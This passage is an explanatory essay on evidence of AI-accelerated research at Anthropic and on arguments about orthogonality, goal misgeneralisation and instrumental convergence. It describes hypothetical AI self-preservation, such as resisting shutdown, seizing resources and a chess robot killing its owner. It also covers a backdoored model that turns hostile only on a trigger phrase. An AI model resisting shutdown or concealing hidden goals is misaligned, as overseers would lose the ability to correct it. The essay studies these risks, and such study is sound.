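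The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

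Unreleased models also make a large difference to the estimate. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes three newer, unreleased models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Anthropic's researchers told METR that the speed-up from AI comes mostly from AI helping people rather than working alone.

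Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of the models. METR's team also disagreed about how to interpret what it saw. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to hide them, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

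METR named several ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow. In the other direction, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical abilities improved.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is still disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models already had, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has now crossed it. Anthropic told investors that it had not yet found any current model to be over the threshold but might reach it soon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement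 threshold*. The company also admitted that it had been slow to notice past accelerations.

### The index for the whole industry

Epoch AI's own index covers public models from every company, and it shows no such doubling in 2026.

| Best model at the time | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

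Epoch estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores rose by about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That could be a small acceleration, but two comparisons between individual models are too few to show one.

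AI capabilities improved faster after 2024, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which Epoch attributes to these models. People developed the technique when AI was still doing very little of their research, so AI doing research probably doesn't explain the faster pace.

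Anthropic could have doubled its own pace without changing the industry's. Epoch's index follows the best public model, so a company that starts behind can improve faster than the index until it catches up. Anthropic's index also uses different tests from Epoch's. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported outside estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was on Epoch's existing trend. On Anthropic's index, the same model was a jump of over eight months of progress in two months, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

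thezvi admits in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. If these are as good as METR's data suggest, and Anthropic or its rivals release models of that standard, Epoch's index should start to rise faster in 2027.

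### METR's time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this method puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. The shortest of the original tasks were single steps that take a programmer a second, and the longest were research problems that take experts eight hours.

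Understanding AI lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 12 hours. The hours are human time on the kinds of task in METR's set, and the model fails half of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. A simple curve through both points is

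chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 289)^0.585),

where *t* is the length of the task in minutes. On this curve, the model would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks, but it could complete 99% only of tasks lasting about seven seconds. The real curve probably isn't the same shape so far out. Still, a research project contains many steps, and a model that often fails at short ones needs somebody to catch its mistakes.

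METR's time horizon measure has stopped working for the strongest models because METR has too few tasks that they fail. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, and it calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are expensive to build and check. The curve of success rate against task length is also shallow, so a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. With ten long tasks, one lucky success changes the measured success rate by ten percentage points, and on the Opus 4.5 curve a change from 50% to 60% corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Forecasting AI Futures extrapolated a horizon of about 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's data can't show whether that is right, so they can't show whether progress accelerated in 2026 either.

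### Whether an explosion has begun

Several writers looked at the evidence in 2026 and saw no intelligence explosion. The technologist Ramez Naam pointed out in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on real research tasks from OpenAI had stayed flat. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from AI into AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

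That last conclusion is compatible with a doubled pace. Suppose better AI gives a company an extra month's worth of progress, which improves the AI enough to give another 0.6 of a month, then another 0.36, and so on. The extra progress would total 2.5 months. If each extra month led to more than one further month, the total would keep growing until something else limited it. Fermi's reactor had the same threshold, at *k* = 1. AI may already be very useful for research while the loop is still below that threshold.

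METR's report, which appeared after Naam's essay, is harder to fit with the view that nothing unusual is happening. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said it wasn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

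The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view to Naam, as do more than 20 researchers in a September 2026 paper, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. By thezvi's simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

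These forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures for the share of research that Claude leads, taking the February figure as 1%, reaches 100% in early 2028. An exponential curve through the same figures reaches 100% in November 2026. That evidently didn't happen, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor, though it might "in the near future". The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate, and under Amdahl's law it would limit the overall speedup.

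Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes limits on this kind of self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop a more capable one, and it wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the 14 days, and that the company decides which research is exempt as safety work.

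The best evidence for an explosion would be a speed-up that keeps rising from one generation of models to the next while computing power grows no faster than before. A constant speed-up of 2 would produce six years of progress at the old pace in three years. If the speed-up were 2 in the first year, 3 in the second and 4.5 in the third, those three years would produce nine and a half years of progress. It would also be evidence for an explosion if Epoch's index rose by well over 15 points a year, particularly if the rise kept getting steeper and unchecked fields such as judgement about which research to pursue improved along with programming.

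If AI came to lead most of the research at Anthropic or OpenAI and progress stayed at about twice its old pace, that would be evidence against an intelligence explosion. It would suggest that experiments, chips or human review were limiting progress. A return to the old pace after a few strong models would also be evidence against an explosion, as would large gains on tests that had little effect on the next round of research. Small changes in either direction will be hard to detect. METR's interval for Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise in the true speed-up from 2 to 2.5 could easily go unnoticed.

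## Whether high intelligence would bring good goals with it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent could in principle have almost any combination of intelligence and final goals. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. The thesis contradicts the view, often given in reply to warnings that a superintelligence might destroy humanity, that anything so intelligent would know better. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

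### Possible, easy or likely

In his definition, Bostrom claims only that such minds are possible. He adds in a note that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

A stronger reading is that a mind with a strange goal would be no harder to build than any other. Yudkowsky defends something close to this in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about steel and factories, so its goal needn't make it any less intelligent. The claim doesn't cover goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. It also concerns the thinking needed to pursue a goal, not the engineering needed to build an agent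 with that goal.

Bostrom reasonably guessed in 2012 that simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. This is less obvious now, because training on human writing produces a model that can discuss kindness long before it produces one that single-mindedly pursues a simple goal.

The argument for danger also depends on present training methods being likely to produce harmful goals, and the mere possibility of a machine with such goals is very weak evidence that they are. Similarly, the fact that an engineer could design a bridge that collapses under the first lorry is almost no evidence that the next bridge will collapse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people in the effective altruism community often defend the claim that such a machine is possible and then talk as if they had shown that it is likely.

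One argument that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals, and not just that it could, relies on counting possible goals. Nearly all of them leave no room for people, so a superintelligence with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be bad for us. But developers don't choose goals at random, just as most books are readable, even though nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, because writers don't choose letters at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that most developers want an AI that people can live with, so if such an AI is about as easy to build as any other, most AI will be like that.

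Agar makes a similar distinction in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to wipe them out, but says Bostrom's thought experiments give no reason to expect AI progress to produce one. He compares controlling AI to making longer-lasting batteries for electric cars, as a problem that nobody has solved yet but that ordinary progress in the field should solve. The comparison is too optimistic, because a driver soon notices a weak battery, while a bad goal might not show until the system had the power to act on it.

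Yudkowsky agrees that the thesis doesn't predict what researchers will build. It even implies that a kind superintelligence is possible. But it does rule out the hope that an AI with bad goals would correct them by itself as it became more intelligent.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard test case is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom (2003) imagined it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It doesn't hate people, but it kills everyone because they are in the way and their atoms are useful. *Paperclip Maximizer* explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips. The example shows that a harmless-sounding goal can be deadly when a very capable agent cares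 about nothing else.

Many readers took the paperclip thought experiment as a story about a careless instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a different failure, in which people give an AI a sensible goal but its internal processes produce another one that looks pointless to us.

A highly intelligent machine could keep a goal that seems silly to us, such as making paperclips, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip-making machine that considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and until it switches, its standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from changing it, it keeps its goal. Yudkowsky compares this to offering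 Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it.

An AI can sometimes have reason to change its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser calculates that there will be more paperclips if it complies, so it rewrites its goal.

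The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't discover that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a fixed goal of this kind, which is part of what his critics deny.

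### Whether it would discover morality

Some critics think there are moral truths, just as there are truths of physics, and that a superintelligence would discover them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't prove the thesis. We can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, yet we expect a far more intelligent AI to accept evolution because it can reason about any subject. In the same way, we might expect it to work out that some things aren't worth doing.

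Somebody who rejects evolution will make wrong predictions about fossils and how bacteria respond to antibiotics, so better reasoning gives her a reason to change her mind. But a paperclip maximiser needn't make any wrong predictions. It could know exactly what people will say about right and wrong, and why they say it, and still go on making paperclips.

Häggström sets out what would have to be true for morality to stop it:

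- some moral claims are true whatever anybody wants,
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones, and
- any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but says nobody should give that combination a probability of zero, so the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if fully rational agents must obey moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction. A machine could likewise be extremely good at getting what it wants and lack whatever else full rationality requires. Some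 philosophers would refuse to call such a machine intelligent, but Yudkowsky replies that the label makes no difference to what the machine can do.

True morality might not favour us either. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a moral superintelligence would have a reason to replace human brains with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies would be used to produce pleasure.

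### One word for two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligence would escape human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, that planning skill can serve any goal. But they deny that the two claims combine into an argument for danger, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first refers to general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, and the second to instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People can also think about their goals and change them. If a superintelligence can do everything people can, it can do this too, and the orthogonality thesis may not apply to it. Fodor made much the same objection in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), and thought that Bostrom also used a third sense, a single quantity like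 IQ.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. Writers who fear superintelligence expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, which Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. An ordinary Go program is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. If a program can think about banks and power supplies, they see no reason why it couldn't also consider whether the game is worth winning. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may lose on purpose because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it.

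Häggström replies that the program could have all of these thoughts. It could understand and agree that killing everyone would reduce the amount of happiness in the world, but it wouldn't care, because its goal is to win at Go. He thinks the adult is also acting on a goal she already has, that the child has a good time, so he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

This is a good reply if the machine has one fixed goal. It is weaker if the machine has many conflicting goals, as people do, because reflection can then change which ones it acts on. Müller and Cannon may well be right that such a superintelligence would revise its goals, but it could drop the goals we like as easily as the ones we don't. Häggström considers the possibility that reflection leads to one of several stable goals, depending on where the machine starts. Developers would then have to learn which starting points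 lead to good goals.

Müller and Cannon think a powerful system with only instrumental intelligence could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### How training can instil the wrong goal

If intelligence doesn't supply good goals, they have to come from training. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews two ways training goes wrong.

The first is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They based the reward on the height of one face of the red brick after the system let go. The system learned to turn the red brick so that this face was higher, instead of stacking it.

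In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happens to score well in training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game, and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The problem is easy to miss during training if keys are scarce. With three keys and ten chests, an agent that pursues keys will pick up all three, and so will an agent that pursues open chests. The difference shows when there are ten keys and three chests, because the first agent will go on to collect seven more keys than it needs to open the chests.

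A better reward would have fixed the problem with the brick but not the problem with the keys, where the researchers were already rewarding the right thing. To fix that, they needed more varied training, including places where keys were plentiful.

Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that developers will miss some, but he doubts that they will grow large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to either give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. Suppose a system scores the loss of human control at minus one million and each paperclip at plus one. It would accept the loss in exchange for two million paperclips. If the total value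 it placed on paperclips could never exceed 1,000, no number of them would be enough.

Thorstad points out that no known case of misgeneralisation is nearly as large as the argument requires, and that many come from very simple systems. He expects the range of errors to narrow as developers train more capable systems in more varied settings. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the brick and the keys as proof of danger, because those cases show that the mechanism exists but not how large a superintelligence's errors will be. However, the lack of larger examples is only weak evidence that larger errors won't occur, since nobody has been able to observe a superintelligence in a setting its developers didn't foresee.

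### Whether models learn values from human writing

Thorstad's other reason for doubt is that language models already understand morality quite well. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that this makes such models much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible. In his example, it gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run medical trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

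A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned a great deal about what matters to people, which is a serious problem for stories in which an AI takes an instruction literally because nobody told it what else matters. But an AI could know what people value without valuing it, just as a good swindler knows exactly what his victims care about and cheats them anyway. The same writing also contains cruelty, fraud and revenge, and a model has to learn about those to predict the text well.

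Companies then train the model to be helpful and harmless, mostly by rewarding answers that people or other models approve of. A model that cared about people would give GPT-4o's answer, but so would one that had only learned which answers win approval. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell us. His test also named the terrible plan and asked the model about it. A harder test would check whether a model working alone rejects a harmful shortcut that nobody has mentioned.

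### The values that current models show

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied about 308,000 conversations in which Claude's answers involved some judgement. They used Claude itself to identify the values it expressed and found 3,307. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Values such as dominance and amorality were rare, and the researchers suspected that they appeared mostly when users had tricked the model into ignoring its training. The study is good evidence that training usually produces the manner Anthropic wants, but weaker evidence about goals, because most users were asking for ordinary help and a model with quite different goals could have given the same answers.

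In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for values that developers hadn't intended. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could explain the choices. It explained them better for more capable models. The choices also implied some disturbing values that no company had tried to teach. GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in one country was worth more than a life in another, and in some cases models ranked their own wellbeing above that of people. But forced choices between hypothetical outcomes may be a poor guide to what a model would do, particularly if it would normally refuse to choose.

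*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether an AI can be capable without having good values. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention ethics or anything outside programming. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

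The extra training Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o changed the values it expressed without changing its level of intelligence. That supports the orthogonality thesis for systems at GPT-4o's level, though it can't show what would happen far above it. The result also shows that training can instil something nobody asked for. However, Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples, which a company would try to keep out of its training data.

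Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. But a developer has to notice the fault before repairing it, which may be difficult. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model was trained to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so it seemed normal to anyone who didn't know to use it.

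## Whether most goals lead to seeking survival and power

Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. If he is right, an AI whose training left it with an odd but seemingly harmless goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might still seek survival and resources. People could also predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goals.

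### What would help with almost any goal

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument before Bostrom. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) imagines a robot built only to play good chess. Unless its designers took special care, he argued, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless people deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

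Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, and a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to pursue each of them.

The first is survival, since the machine can't calculate anything once it is turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain this to his friends. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself and move between computers, so survival in the ordinary sense may matter less to it than to a person. For example, the pi machine would have a reason to let a faster machine with the same goal replace it.

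Like the paperclip maximiser, it would have a reason to keep its goal unchanged, with a few exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and covered situations that would almost never arise. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro credits another exception to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent could give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals inspect the change. Rivals who knew that it would retaliate however much it harmed itself would be less likely to attack.

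Better thinking helps because a faster algorithm produces more digits in every later hour. Better information usually helps too. In standard decision theory, free information never makes an agent's choices worse on average, though it doesn't help if it wouldn't change any of them. So an agent can reach a point where more thinking doesn't help. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

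Better technology would give the pi machine faster chips and cheaper energy. An agent might still choose not to develop some technologies because they cost too much or would help its enemies. Bostrom's example is a world government that avoids technology useful to rebels.

Finally, more matter and energy would let the machine build more computers. Its goal gives no weight to the people who own those resources now, so it could be as dangerous to people as the paperclip maximiser. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). If its owner keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

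These arguments identify benefits. They don't say what the benefits would cost the agent, or what else it might care about.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent chooses actions that collect as much reward as possible over time.

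Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. Shutdown is a fourth end state, because the agent can never leave it. The agent maximizes its average reward over the very long run, so only the end state matters. If we draw all four rewards at random from the same range, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best in one case in four, and the agent stays on in the other three. If staying on kept 999 end states open, shutdown would be best in one case in 1,000.

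The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that "most" reward functions favour staying on. They prove that, for any starting rewards, the rearrangements that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour another end state.

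They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average covers many possible reward functions. *V*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from *s* onward, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much each step counts compared with the step before it. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step.

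If each reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A position from which the agent can move directly to A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. So staying on gives the agent more power, and it is also usually the better choice.

In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding the ghosts is best under most ways of scoring the game, including ones that are nothing like the real score. This is a good answer to the view that only a machine with human instincts would try to survive, because the model contains nothing resembling fear.

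### What the theorem depends on

The theorem treats every rearrangement of the rewards alike, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

It also assumes that the agent finds the best possible course of action. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems rarely do so, and that in most real tasks the agent can't see all of the relevant information. In their example, some sequence of actions would lead a lottery player to the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say she has the power to win, because she doesn't know which ticket to choose.

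*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes two later papers that weaken this assumption. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that needn't be optimal, provided that people could redirect them toward different goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent that had learned some goal consistent with its training, and argued that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also mathematical, so it doesn't show that real systems learn goals in the way Krakovna and Kramar assume.

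Omohundro had a separate reason to expect advanced AI to maximise something. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for each trip and end up where it started with less money. An AI that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws, and Omohundro thought the result would be an agent with a consistent utility function. But an agent could avoid this loss more simply, by remembering that it has already been round once and refusing to go again. Thorstad also notes that the assumption that AI agents will maximise expected utility can be disputed.

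Even for a perfect maximiser, the less powerful position is sometimes better. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of them. The long road gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But if each town is equally likely to be the best, the short road is the right choice two times out of three. Turner and colleagues include an environment with these numbers to show that seeking power can be a detour.

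They also say that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Whether an agent would pursue what helps it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that people who defend the thesis often establish a weak claim and then rely on a much stronger one. He distinguishes three claims:

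- Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". The argument for catastrophe needs the third.

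Thorstad compares an AI with himself. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain. He adds that very few people try to gain total control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

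The comparison shows that power can be useful to an agent that still won't seize it. But Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values. Without them, and with no risk of prison, little would stop him except the effort involved and perhaps already having enough money. The pi machine has no such values and never has enough digits, so the comparison gives no reason to expect restraint from it. The comparison does give a reason to expect restraint from an AI with something like human scruples, but researchers don't yet know how reliably training produces those.

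Human restraint is also weak evidence that an AI wouldn't try to take over the world, since almost nobody has had the opportunity. People who did have nearly unchecked power over others, such as slave owners and colonial governors, often treated those under them in ways they would have condemned if done to their own neighbours. So even an AI with roughly human scruples might not be safe if it had far more power than any person has had.

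Thorstad's third claim may be stronger than the argument for danger requires. It concerns a wide range of agents, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument is Thorstad's leading example, claims only that some misaligned systems would seek power over people in high-impact ways. If one very capable system in a hundred did so, Thorstad's third claim would be false, but a catastrophe could still happen. Thorstad could reply that instrumental convergence would then explain very little. Somebody would have to show which systems would be exceptions and why developers would build them.

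He also points out that an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, for example by making itself so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. And Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only a good position from which to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save whales would seek that kind of power too, and people might be glad if it succeeded.

### What random goals can show

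Thorstad uses an example he calls Dreamland to challenge the way the theorem counts end states. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose there are nine of these dream states, and A, B and C are still the only other end states. If we draw the rewards at random, the best state is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would now enter Dreamland and stay there, and engineers could solve the problem by adding more dream states.

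This is hard to believe, because the pi machine would get no digits in any of the nine dream states and would value them all equally. Thorstad says that anyone who gives this answer must also abandon the original counting argument. He is right about the counting, but the pi machine still has a reason to avoid shutdown, which comes from its goal rather than the number of states.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any real agent by rearranging its rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a man who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, he would prefer a crime under most rearrangements. That doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't set his values at random. AI training doesn't set a system's values at random either, so we can't treat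 the proportion of rearrangements under which a system would prefer survival as the probability that a trained system will prefer it.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He found that such an agent would be somewhat more likely to keep its desires unchanged, to choose options that leave less to chance, and to choose options that give it more choices later. These are only biases, so an agent could still do the opposite. He found no similar bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list. Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that we "should not give better than even odds" to the agent protecting itself.

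This seems to contradict the example with four end states because that example treats shutdown as a single outcome. But the world goes on after an AI stops, and random desires can be about that world too. If the agent can choose among three ways for the world to go on without it, as well as A, B and C, then half the time the outcome it likes best will be one in which it is shut down.

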